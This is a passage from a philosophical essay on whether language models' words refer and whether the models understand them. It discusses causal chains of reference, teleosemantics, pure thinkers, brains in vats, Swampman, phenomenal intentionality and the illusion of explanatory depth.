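Green's alternative relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", aware only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. "Mbwa" still refers to dogs, and the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. If dust happened to settle into the same letters, they would not be words, because grammar played no part in forming them. Models respond to grammar, so Green concludes that their output consists of real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, Green's covers words such as "and" and "perhaps".

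Sensitivity to grammar may not be enough, however. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that if you keep replacing nouns with other nouns and verbs with other verbs, you get sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. They think a model's new sentences are meaningful because the model also responds to whether text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

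Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same word patterns as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that the training isn't sensitive to meaning. But an externalist should expect the parameters to be the same. She will say that each model's words mean what its own community means by them, much as "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth.

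### Photocopies, new names and the rest of the vocabulary

Lederman and Mahowald say that a word an author writes refers in the basic way, while the same word on a photocopy refers derivatively, because of its causal connection to the original. The copied word refers even if the page blew into the machine and nobody reads the copy. Its reference depends on who wrote the text, which makes it slightly different from derived meaning in the usual sense, where ink gets its meaning from the people who interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of a model's output could refer in the same derivative way, even when the sentences are new. For example, a simple program that replaced "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would produce a new sentence that is false but meaningful.

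Lederman and Mahowald also found a case that this account can't easily handle: models sometimes name things they have just invented. For example, a model might write a short story or a program and give it a title nobody has used before, so no earlier use could supply the title's reference. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, but he doesn't explain how something without intentions could stipulate that a name applies to whatever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem disappears if models have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has these whenever they explain its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

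Baggio and Murphy (2024) replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposite tradition, semantic internalism, which locates meaning in the speaker's mind. They accepted that chains of use can give reference to a narrow class of expressions in a model's output, such as the name "Peano", but warned against extending this to language in general. Noam Chomsky, the best-known internalist, had used "London" to show why even names are more complicated than they look. We can say that London is unhappy, ugly and polluted, and that it ought to be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away. It's hard to find one object in the world that all of this could be true of.

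Koch extends his argument beyond names to words that people could introduce using samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in this glass, and he thinks "tiger" and even "money" work similarly. This covers a large part of the vocabulary, but not words like "tall", which apply to a thing only relative to a comparison. If the internalists are right about the remaining words, a model that lacks reference for them lacks nothing that we have. Their objection therefore limits how much the externalist has shown, but it doesn't show that the model is worse off than we are.

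### States that have a job to do

Chains explain how words refer, while teleosemantics tries to explain how internal states come to be about things before there are any words. In its standard example, certain cells in a frog fire when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog snaps at it. The thing is usually a fly, but the cells fire just as well at a pellet an experimenter throws. If their firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never make a mistake.

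Teleosemantics avoids this by defining what the cells signal in terms of their history. Frogs have these cells because firing at flies helped earlier frogs to eat. The cells are therefore for signalling flies, in the same sense that hearts are for pumping blood, and firing at a pellet is an error. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the cells signal. Ruth Millikan would say that they signal food, because food is what benefited earlier frogs, while Karen Neander would say that they signal something small, dark and moving, because that is what they respond to. Frogs' ancestors rarely met one without the other, so their history doesn't clearly favour either answer.

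Coelho Mollo and Millière combine two requirements from this tradition. An internal state must carry information about something, and its history must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can easily meet the first requirement, because the training text carries information about the things its writers dealt with. Similarly, most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

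The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look at the training that follows pretraining. In their simplest example, judges read pairs of answers and mark which one is more accurate. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers survive this process because of how they relate to the facts, so tracking the facts becomes their function. When a model still makes things up, some of its states are failing to perform that function, like the frog's cells when they fire at a pellet.

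The argument has the same weakness as the frog example. Judges can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If they share a misconception, training favours states that track it, and the function of those states might be to match people's opinions rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, because they treat these theories as tools for scientific explanation. That is reasonable for frogs, where the answer matters little. But with language models, the critics care mostly about the difference between representing the world and representing what people say about it. Training that rewards a program only if it runs correctly avoids this problem, though the states it selects would be about programs, not lakes or tigers.

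Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough for reference in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. They cite the Othello model, whose internal representation of the board seems to have developed because it improved the model's predictions. They accept that few areas are as orderly as a board game.

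On this theory, images aren't automatically an advantage. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states are about the things in the pictures, because training rewarded it only for correct matches. Grindrod (2024) objected that fine-tuning is too minor a step to give a model meaning it lacked, since models are impressive before it begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière answered that being impressive is separate from having original meaning, since many simple animals have states with original meaning but produce nothing remarkable.

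### Identical models with different histories

A theory that relies on history can treat two identical things differently, and Søgaard uses this against the view that reference arises only through fine-tuning. If a pretrained model's parameters were already the best possible, fine-tuning could leave them unchanged. The models before and after would then have identical parameters, yet only the later one would refer. Developers constantly copy models, back them up and modify the copies, so Søgaard thinks the view has the absurd result that some copies understand and others don't because of how they were made.

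Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, in a related case, two identical models could differ in meaning. If pretraining alone happened to give a model the same parameters as a fully trained one, the states that owed their meaning to fine-tuning in the original would lack that meaning in the duplicate. They would say much the same of Swampman, a person assembled by chance when lightning strikes. Their view seems less absurd for ordinary copies than Søgaard suggests. A copy of a fine-tuned model has its parameters because fine-tuning selected them, so it can inherit their functions. We also accept that history alone can distinguish otherwise identical things, such as a banknote and a perfect forgery.

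Søgaard's case of the unchanged model is harder to accept. One could say that fine-tuning tested the later model and would have changed it if it had failed the test, as natural selection can preserve a trait without changing it. But the two models would answer every question the same way, for the same internal reasons, so they have the same internal understanding. His argument therefore works much better against a history-based theory of *understanding* than against one of reference.

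Søgaard also raises a difficulty for theories that rely only on communicative chains. A model's random initial parameters influence what it learns. Two models that start with different parameters and train on the same text belong to the same chains, so such a theory can't explain any difference between them. He isn't sure that it has to. Two pupils can leave the same lesson with very different ideas of Peano and still both refer to him.

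His own position combines the two approaches. He thinks names are most naturally tied to their bearers by chains, while colour words can get their reference from the way a model's internal map matches the colours. This fits the evidence about as well as any single theory. It also means that one system could connect different words to the world in different ways, so asking whether "the model" has reference may be too coarse a question.

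### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference through text but thinks a chain from a word to an object leaves out too much. Rhee suggests that we understand reference through "referential profiles". A profile is an organised set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes, which together lead people to the same thing. Someone with a good profile for "Paris" can tell the city in France from the one in Texas, accept a correction, and return to the subject later. We can't look into other people's minds for a link between word and object, so we judge what they are referring to by abilities like these.

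Rhee argues that people's profiles leave traces in what they write, that training converts these traces into numerical relations spread across a model's parameters, and that the context then reactivates the relevant relations. Rhee cites research that found emotion-related directions and components for particular entities inside models, and concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference without human understanding.

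The proposal addresses how a model uses the name it has inherited, which a chain does not explain. But the Peano case is a problem for it as an account of what reference *is*, because Lucy has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him. The Earthman and his double are also a problem, because they have matching profiles for "water" but refer to different liquids. A profile seems to be good evidence that someone is referring, and a better description of how well she understands what she is referring to.

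### Referring while understanding little

Lucy and a historian of mathematics refer to the same man, although Lucy understands hardly anything about him. Twin Earth was the reverse case, in which two speakers had the same understanding but referred to different things. So reference and understanding can vary independently, and the fact that a model's words refer would be little evidence that it understands them. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right not to infer understanding from reference.

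Lucy still understands a good deal. She knows what a person is and roughly what a proof is, and she can ask her teacher who Peano was and whether he is still alive. She understands his name poorly, but she knows thousands of other words well. A photocopy of the web page is a more extreme case, because the name on it refers to Peano even though the photocopier understands nothing.

A text-only model differs from both. It may be able to say far more about Peano than Lucy can, but it has borrowed every word it uses, including "person" and "proof". Kripke's account doesn't limit how many words a speaker can borrow. But his examples all involve people with other sources of meaning, so our confidence about those people doesn't automatically carry over to a system that has none.

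If such a system can borrow reference, its output can be wrong about particular things, which relations among symbols alone couldn't make possible. When a model repeats the claim about incompleteness, the sentence it produces is false of Peano, however consistent the rest of its output is. On the chain account, the mistake belongs to the sentence, and a photocopy of the web page contains the same mistake. On the teleosemantic account, it can also be the model's own mistake, because training gave some of its internal states the function of representing such things correctly.

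## Thinkers cut off from the world

A text-only model is trained on text by people who live among the things they write about, so it isn't completely cut off from the world. Philosophers have imagined thinkers with less contact than that. Some have never sensed anything, others sense only what a computer sends them, and one has no past. These cases are useful because they remove different parts of our normal connection to the world.

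### The floating man

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described the oldest case around 1027. Adamson and Benevich (2018) translate the main passage in *The Thought Experimental Method*. Avicenna asks you to imagine that God creates you all at once, fully formed, hovering in a void or in air so still that you can't feel it. You can't see anything outside yourself, and your limbs are spread so they don't touch. According to Avicenna, you wouldn't doubt that you exist, but you wouldn't affirm that you have a hand, a heart or a brain, or any length, width or depth. In another passage, in *Selections on the Floating Man*, he adds that you hear nothing. He concludes that the self is distinct from the body, because "What is itself the unknown is not the known."

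The usual objection is that someone can be certain that Cicero existed and have no opinion about Tully, although they were the same man. The floating man could likewise be certain that his soul exists without affirming that his body does, even if the soul were part of the body. Adamson and Benevich think Avicenna relied on a further assumption, that anyone who grasps what a thing essentially is can grasp everything that belongs to its essence. For example, we can understand what a triangle is without thinking of equal sides, so having equal sides is not part of being a triangle.

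This dispute doesn't affect a more modest use of the example. The medieval philosopher Matthew of Aquasparta used it to argue that people can be aware of themselves without any knowledge from the senses. His argument needs only the premise that the floating man would know he exists. Avicenna doesn't defend this premise in the main passage, because he expects a perceptive reader to see that it is true. Even if it is, the floating man still has senses that he isn't using, and he might feel his heartbeat or imagine things. So the example suggests at most that someone can think without ever having *used* their eyes and ears.

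### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers thinkers with no senses at all. He argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which says that anyone who has a thought must have been able to sense something at that time or earlier. The thesis therefore allows for a person who loses all her senses and goes on thinking. It covers every possible thinker, which makes it stronger than what many empiricists believed. Aristotle and Aquinas, for example, thought that humans need the senses to think but that angels don't.

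Chalmers uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that can think but has never been able to sense. He counts something as sensing if it involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation, so a pure thinker has none of these. It also has no bodily sensations or mental imagery.

Chalmers knows of no human example, and thinks that a person born without any working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. He therefore turns to fiction. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, an AI system gradually begins to think before it has senses. Sawyer's system may hear voices in its head, but we can leave those out. Suppose that it starts by judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers then argues as follows:

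1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. If something is conceivable at first sight, it is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to reject either its conceivability or the step from conceivability to possibility.
3. There is no convincing defeater in this case.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The second premise has to allow for defeaters because some impossible things seem conceivable. Someone who knows no chemistry can apparently conceive of water that contains no hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. Thinking might similarly have a hidden nature that involves the senses. In that case, a system without senses that did arithmetic would only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

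He looks for such a hidden nature in several theories of mind, and separates a weak form of each theory from a strong one.

| Theory | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of some concepts, such as "red" | It is part of every concept, including "two" |
| Externalism | Relations to the environment help to make up some thoughts, such as thoughts about water | They help to make up all thoughts |
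| Extended mind | Tools outside the head, such as a notebook, are part of some thinking | They are part of all thinking |
| Embodied mind | Processes in the body are part of some thinking | They are part of all thinking |

Only strong forms of concept empiricism would rule out a pure thinker, and Chalmers thinks the evidence supports only weak forms. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz defend a strong form for humans. But Chalmers reports that most researchers now think human cognition uses both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that the evidence on mathematics clearly favours the non-sensory kind. Even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts without a sensory basis.

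The standard arguments for externalism also don't show that all thought depends on the world outside the thinker. Putnam's Twin Earth argument works for "water", but not for every concept. Burge's example of the man with arthritis can be adapted to any concept, even "two", because a person can always defer to other speakers about a word. But this doesn't show that everyone who thinks about two is deferring to someone. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that the mind can extend into a notebook, which can be part of a person's memory because it does the same job as memory in the head. Their argument depends on some memory being in the head. On the embodied mind, Chalmers mostly relies on recent reviews, and adds that arithmetic may require mental acts but hardly seems to require moving one's limbs.

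These replies show that someone can accept the usual arguments for all four theories without accepting the sense-thought thesis. They don't show the thesis is false, and Chalmers himself calls them quick and far from conclusive. A supporter of teleosemantics, for example, believes in strong externalism for reasons unrelated to Twin Earth, and Chalmers doesn't discuss those reasons.

The first premise is also more open to dispute than it looks. A pure thinker has no outputs, so all we can picture is a series of internal states. To conceive of these states as a proof about prime numbers, and not just as states an engineer could label as one, we have to suppose that they already mean something. Searle would say that this is the point in dispute. Chalmers would presumably answer that schminking is good enough, since he thinks an AI system that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.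 This seems right for internal understanding, because a system that draws the right conclusions and corrects its mistakes has what we were asking about, whatever we call it. The answer is less convincing for original meaning.

The argument is also about whether a pure thinker could exist, not whether it could learn its concepts. Harnad's first-language learner has to acquire meanings, but a pure thinker might have all its concepts from the moment it is switched on.

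### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers gives a pure thinker a fairly large stock of concepts. It could have logical ones such as "and" and "exists", arithmetical ones, the concept of itself, and concepts of thinking, cause, law, part and truth. With these it could also speculate about a world outside itself. The slides for his original lecture, Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, give two examples in logical notation:

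- ∃x (thinks(x) & x ≠ me): there is a thinker other than me.
- ∃y cause(y, this thought): something causes this thought.

A pure thinker could even entertain a physics-like hypothesis that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* related by certain laws. If it can observe its own thoughts, it might notice patterns in them and develop a basic theory of what produces them.

Newman objected that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about the world, and his objection threatens this last group of thoughts. Chalmers can reply that the pure thinker's hypotheses are about causes and laws, and that most of the relations Newman could make up are neither causal nor lawful. He also thinks it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for a concept like "cause". But then all the pure thinker's thoughts about the outside world depend on a few very general concepts, and a critic who doubts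 that its symbols mean anything will also doubt that its symbol for "cause" does.

There is also much that a pure thinker couldn't fully understand. *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), from a debate a few months after the lecture, gives redness and how to ride a bicycle as examples. A pure thinker would be like the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. It might know how colours are related mathematically and understand balance and steering in theory. It couldn't think "that one" about an object in front of it, and it could think about Barack Obama or water only under a description such as "the stuff with such-and-such characteristics". Chalmers finds space and time harder to judge. He suspects that part of our concept of space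 comes from perceiving it, but that a pure thinker might get a concept of time from the way its thoughts follow one another.

A thinker cut off from the world would have fewer of these gaps if it could read. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces language but has no other senses. He thinks it could pick up the name "Obama" from other speakers and use the name to think about Obama. If there were one pure thinker/talker on Earth and an identical one on Twin Earth, they would refer to different liquids by "water". Neither would fully understand "red", though.

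The philosopher Catherine Wilson thinks Descartes should have admitted that souls without bodies would be "almost nothing", capable at most of thoughts without images and a kind of intellectual memory. Chalmers grants that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he doesn't think a life of mathematics and speculation amounts to almost nothing.

He also says that when an ordinary person leaves Mary's black-and-white room, seeing red may help her answer questions about colour that she used to find difficult. But if Mary is an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that she could answer any question that she couldn't have answered inside. So what an ideal Mary lacks in the room is an experience, and perhaps a way of thinking about red that comes with it, rather than an ability to draw inferences or correct mistakes. Whether her understanding of red is incomplete therefore depends on which sort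 of understanding we mean.

### Three verdicts on a brain in a vat

A pure thinker has no sensory experience, whereas a brain in a vat has as much as we do. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) describes the usual version. A scientist keeps a brain alive and connects it to a computer that simulates a world. The computer sends the brain the signals a body would send. When the brain sends out the signals for walking, the simulated body walks and the incoming signals change to match. Suppose the brain has always been in the vat. It has never been near a tree, but it has had experiences just like ours of climbing trees and sitting under them. It now thinks, "There is a tree in front of me."

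In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam imagined a brain in a vat that gets its experiences from a computer. He supposed that the vat and the computer came into existence by chance, so nobody who had seen a tree helped design them. In his view, the brain's word "tree" can't refer to trees, because nothing connects it with them. The word might refer to trees "in the image", or to the electrical impulses or parts of the program that produce the brain's experiences of trees. The same goes for "brain" and "vat". So when the brain thinks that it is a brain in a vat, it isn't thinking about real vats, and its thought isn't true. Putnam concluded that "we are brains in a vat" can't be true when we think it.

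Chalmers agrees that the brain is connected to a computer and not to our trees, but argues that most of what it believes is true. His argument starts with three claims that anyone might consider about our own world:

- Computation underlies physics, so that particles are made of bits.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Our minds are also outside physical space and time, but interact with it.

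Someone who discovered that all three claims were true would be very surprised, but trees would still exist, and we would have learned something about what they are made of. Chalmers then argues that being a lifelong brain in a vat amounts to these three claims being true, if we add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. So the brain is right that it has a body and that there is a tree in front of it. From outside, we see a brain without legs in a dark laboratory, but what the brain calls its legs are part of the computed world, and those legs exist.

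This verdict depends on a computed world that makes the beliefs true. Chalmers starts with a computer that tracks every particle. If random signals happened to give a brain a lifetime of orderly experience, nothing would correspond to the trees it seemed to see, and his argument wouldn't apply.

Hanley (2016) uses the meaning of kind terms in ordinary language to argue that Chalmers's view doesn't defeat scepticism, even if it is attractive in other ways. Terence Horgan rejects the view itself. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to him and two other critics, Horgan's case rests partly on a "Cartesian intuition" that most of what such a brain believes about its world is false. Most people share this intuition when they first hear the story. But we hear it as outsiders, and by "tree" we mean the trees outside the vat, so the intuition may only show that the brain would be wrong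 if its words meant what ours do.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend phenomenal intentionality, the view that some of what our thoughts are about depends only on what our conscious experience is like. This gives Horgan a reason to think that a brain in a vat means what we mean. Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked, and the brain is your phenomenal duplicate, meaning that its experiences are exactly like yours throughout your lives. The brain's experience also presents a crooked picture, and each experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. You would both check in the same way, by seeming to fetch a level and hold it against the frame. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two experiences have the same truth conditions. Since they think experience depends only on the brain, they take this shared content to be narrow, meaning that it doesn't depend on the outside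 world.

Horgan and Tienson accept that you and the brain can refer to different things. You can both have a thought that seems to be about a man called Bill Clinton, but yours refers to Clinton, while the brain's refers to nobody because it has never been suitably related to any such person. For Putnam, the brain may be thinking about parts of a program. For Chalmers, it has true thoughts about a computed tree. For Horgan and Tienson, it thinks, in the same sense we do, that there is a tree, and it is mistaken.

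If Horgan and Tienson are right, experience can also settle what a thought is about, which the relations among symbols can't do. Quine suggested that nothing settles whether someone is talking about rabbits or about collections of undetached rabbit parts, since a tail on one is also a tail on the other. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking that rabbits have tails is plainly different, for the thinker, from thinking the corresponding thought about rabbit parts. That is true, but it doesn't show that the difference in experience makes the first thought a thought about rabbits. The two thoughts might feel different because they involve different concepts, and something else might determine what those concepts refer to.

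Bailey and Richards (2013) raise a related objection in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*. If experience determines content, the two must vary together in a certain way, and Bailey and Richards think the arguments don't establish this, especially for thoughts that aren't perceptions. The crooked picture example has the same gap. A person who looks inward finds an experience that seems to be about a picture, but she would find the same thing if it were about pictures only because she had grown up among them.

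The philosopher Brian Loar gives a more cautious version in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*. He imagines being shown a series of lemons that look alike and thinking "that's yellow" about each one, then learning that some were hallucinations. All of his thoughts still seem to have been directed at something in the same way, though some had no real object. Loar thinks an isolated brain's thoughts would have this directedness too, but would not refer to the things ours do. He also thinks that a theory of conceptual roles leaves this directedness out, because such roles are "too blank" to be what we find when we reflect on our own thinking.

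Loar disagrees with Horgan and Tienson about how much an isolated brain shares with us. He doubts that it can think about spatial relations, such as being between two things, because our grasp of these relations seems to depend partly on seeing and touching examples. Being crooked is also a spatial property, so if Loar is right about space, experience alone doesn't determine that the picture has to be crooked. The brain would then share with us a way of pointing at things, but not a condition that the world has to meet.

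### Swampman

The brain in a vat has had a lifetime of experience but no contact with trees. In 1987 Donald Davidson described the opposite case, a being who can interact with the world but has no past experience. Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

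Davidson held that there is still a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean what Davidson meant by "house" either, because he didn't learn the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts.

This seems right about particular people and events. If Swampman says he remembers his wedding, he is wrong, because he has never had one. It is much harder to believe about arithmetic. Suppose that in his first minute someone gives him a pencil and asks whether 91 is prime. He tries dividing it by seven, gets thirteen, and says it isn't. If he had copied the number down wrongly, he would have noticed and started again. Schooling would normally explain this ability, but he has it without any schooling. By the ordinary tests he has internal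 understanding from the start, and his word "water" may come to refer to water as he drinks it and washes in it, without any change in how he reasons.

On Horgan and Tienson's view, Swampman's first thoughts share some content with Davidson's because his experiences are the same. But this view assumes that experience doesn't depend on history. The philosopher Fred Dretske explained experience in terms of functions that a creature's states get from its history, and he accepted that Swampman would have no experiences.

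Peter Unger had already described a similar being in 1966. It is exactly like a thinker who has lost all her senses, except that it began in that state and never had any. If it can think, Chalmers's version of the sense-thought thesis is false. Chalmers notes that a believer in sensory grounding could retreat to the claim that thinkers need some present capacity of a sensory kind, such as imagery, however they got it.

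Davidson later said that Swampman embarrassed him, because stories about things that never happen are a poor way to test our intuitions about thought. This is also a good reason to be cautious about pure thinkers and brains in vats, particularly when a conclusion depends mainly on our intuitive reaction to the story.

### If there is no experience

We imagine everyone in these stories as conscious. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, and not all of the verdicts hold if we suppose that a system has none.

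Phenomenal intentionality doesn't carry over to systems without experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, the theory holds that all intentional states are either experiences or importantly related to experiences. Horgan and Tienson add that a thinker can't have wide content, which depends on its surroundings, without the content that experience provides. On this view, a system without experience would have no thoughts about anything, and connecting it to a camera would help only if the camera also gave it experiences. So if someone who accepts this theory denies that a text-only model understands, their reason should be that it isn't conscious rather than that it lacks sensors.

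Davidson's verdict does carry over, because it depends only on history, and so does Putnam's. In the same chapter as the brain in a vat, Putnam described a machine that could talk very well about apples and the scenery of New England, but had no eyes or hands. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam recognised that the programmers had seen apples, but thought this connection was too weak for the machine's words to refer to apples, partly because the machine would carry on the same if apples stopped existing. That reason seems to rule out too much. Lucy, who has read one false sentence about Peano, would also carry on the same whatever had happened to him, yet she refers to him. Putnam's verdict is more secure for the vat, where no one has ever seen a tree, than for a machine that has learned from people who have.

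Chalmers's conclusion about the brain in a vat could also apply to a text-only model, since he states it for any "cognitive system" that exchanges inputs and outputs with a simulated world, and he doesn't mention what the inputs feel like in his reasoning. But it applies only if the system has beliefs, and a text-only model is only loosely comparable to a brain in a vat. The brain's actions affect what it perceives next, whereas a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it is trained on. That text is also a record of a world rather than a running simulation of one.

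Chalmers supposes that pure thinkers are conscious, but says they would still be possible if all experience were sensory, provided that a being with no experience can think. His argument doesn't establish that such a being can. He claims only to have removed one reason for denying that language models think, and says he has not argued that they do.

In the debate, Chalmers distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one does. He suggested that the language models of 2023 might do the first but not the second, and that at some point whether they "really" understand becomes a verbal question. But we can also ask whether a system has command of the relations among its concepts. A program that looked up every reply in an enormous list could behave as if it understood without having that command. The answer depends on how the system works inside, which researchers can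 investigate, as they did with the Othello model, without knowing whether the system has experiences.

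## The sense of understanding and how it can be wrong

A person can grasp how her concepts relate to one another without any particular feeling that she does. But because the grasp and the feeling usually occur together, people are tempted to treat the feeling as proof, as Searle did when he relied on the report of the man in the Chinese room.

### What it is like to understand

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson compared Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the same news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach both men, but Strawson thought their experiences obviously differ, because only Jacques has the experience of understanding what the newsreader says.

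Part of the difference is surely that Jacques hears separate words, while Jack hears a more or less continuous stream of sound. Jacques may also picture the events or feel alarmed by them. A critic could say that there is no experience of understanding beyond these differences. Harnad's sentence "I've lost a pound" is a better test, because it sounds the same with either meaning, but he and Economos couldn't settle such cases by introspection.

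Strawson accepted that people can have the experience of understanding even when they misunderstand. If Jacques mistakes one minister's name for another's and gets the whole story wrong, the broadcast will seem just as intelligible to him as if he had got it right.

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes grasping a fact from merely believing it. Someone who sees no colours might believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping that they are. One theory explains the difference by the inferences a thinker can draw, but Bourget finds it more plausible that grasping depends on phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. On his theory, a system without experience would grasp nothing, however well it reasoned.

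The tomato example works best if the colour-blind person knows as much about colour as Jackson's Mary. If she still fails to grasp that tomatoes are red, something besides inference must be missing. But colour is a favourable case for Bourget, because most of us know what red is by seeing it. It is less clear what experience someone needs to grasp that there is no largest prime number. A mathematician who can prove this still understands it when she is thinking about something else. Bourget could answer that she grasps it only when she has it in mind, and that the rest of the time she merely has the ability to grasp it. That is a reasonable way to use "grasp", but internal understanding is much closer to the ability.

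In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished the ability to continue a series from the experience of understanding it. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another tries to work out how the series continues. Suddenly he says, "Now I can go on!" He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that it was easy. None of these is the same as understanding the series, since even the formula could occur to him without his knowing how to use it. If he then writes 41 and 55, that is much better evidence that he understands than his exclamation was.

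### When the impression is false

In 2002 the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. He traced this sense largely to hindsight bias and overconfidence. People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, and people are often surer of their answers than their record justifies. Either bias could make a bad explanation feel satisfying. Henk de Regt replied in 2004 that scientists also need the ability to use a theory, which is a kind of understanding but not a feeling. That seems right, but it doesn't make the feeling good evidence that an explanation is correct.

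The sense of understanding may also be missing when the explanation is good. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) suggests that consciousness might still seem mysterious after someone has a scientific theory of it.

Also in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments that measured how far people overrate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they had to write down every causal step. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after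 they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so growing more modest as the experiment went on can't fully explain the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also overestimate their knowledge because they feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

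The participants discovered the gap when they tried to connect one step to the next and couldn't. They didn't have to take a can opener apart. A thinker cut off from the world could presumably discover a gap in the same way, since the test only requires her to use the concepts she has. But the test would miss a fluent explanation that was completely wrong, because its writer would have no reason to lower her rating until she read the expert's account.

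In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) asks whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions, given that scientific explanations are always incomplete. He argues that scientists can avoid these illusions by treating every explanation as provisional. An incomplete understanding becomes an illusion only if the person takes it to be more complete than it is.

### Does understanding have to be true?

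Someone can explain a subject fluently while relying on a false theory. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig argued that she can't understand the subject through that theory if its central claims are false, though he allows some mistakes in peripheral claims. He thinks understanding consists largely in grasping how pieces of information fit together.

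Catherine Elgin disagrees, because science relies heavily on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law helps physicists understand real ones. Elgin also points out that Copernicus was wrong to think that the Earth moves in a circle around the sun, but surely understood its motion better than people who thought it stood still. A defender of Kvanvig can reply that physicists believe that real gases behave approximately as the gas law describes, which is true, and don't believe the law's false parts. This reply doesn't help with Copernicus, who did believe that the Earth's orbit was circular.

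Suppose a chemist in 1775 has mastered phlogiston theory, according to which anything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. A candle goes out under a glass jar because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston. A heated metal turns into a powder, called a calx, because it has lost its phlogiston. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so it must be rich in phlogiston, and heating a calx with charcoal should turn it back into metal, which it does. The chemist would have more trouble explaining why the calx weighs more than the metal did. In fact there is no phlogiston. The metal combines with oxygen when it becomes a calx, and the charcoal removes the oxygen.

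She clearly understands phlogiston theory. She can draw its consequences, apply it to new cases and correct a student who misuses it. Kvanvig can accept this, because her beliefs about what the theory claims are true. He would deny that she understands burning, since her central belief about it is false. Elgin could credit her with some understanding even of burning, because phlogiston theory correctly treats burning and the formation of a calx as the same kind of process, and it predicts what charcoal will do. Since Elgin still expects an account to fit the evidence, Elgin can say that the oxygen theory gives a better understanding.

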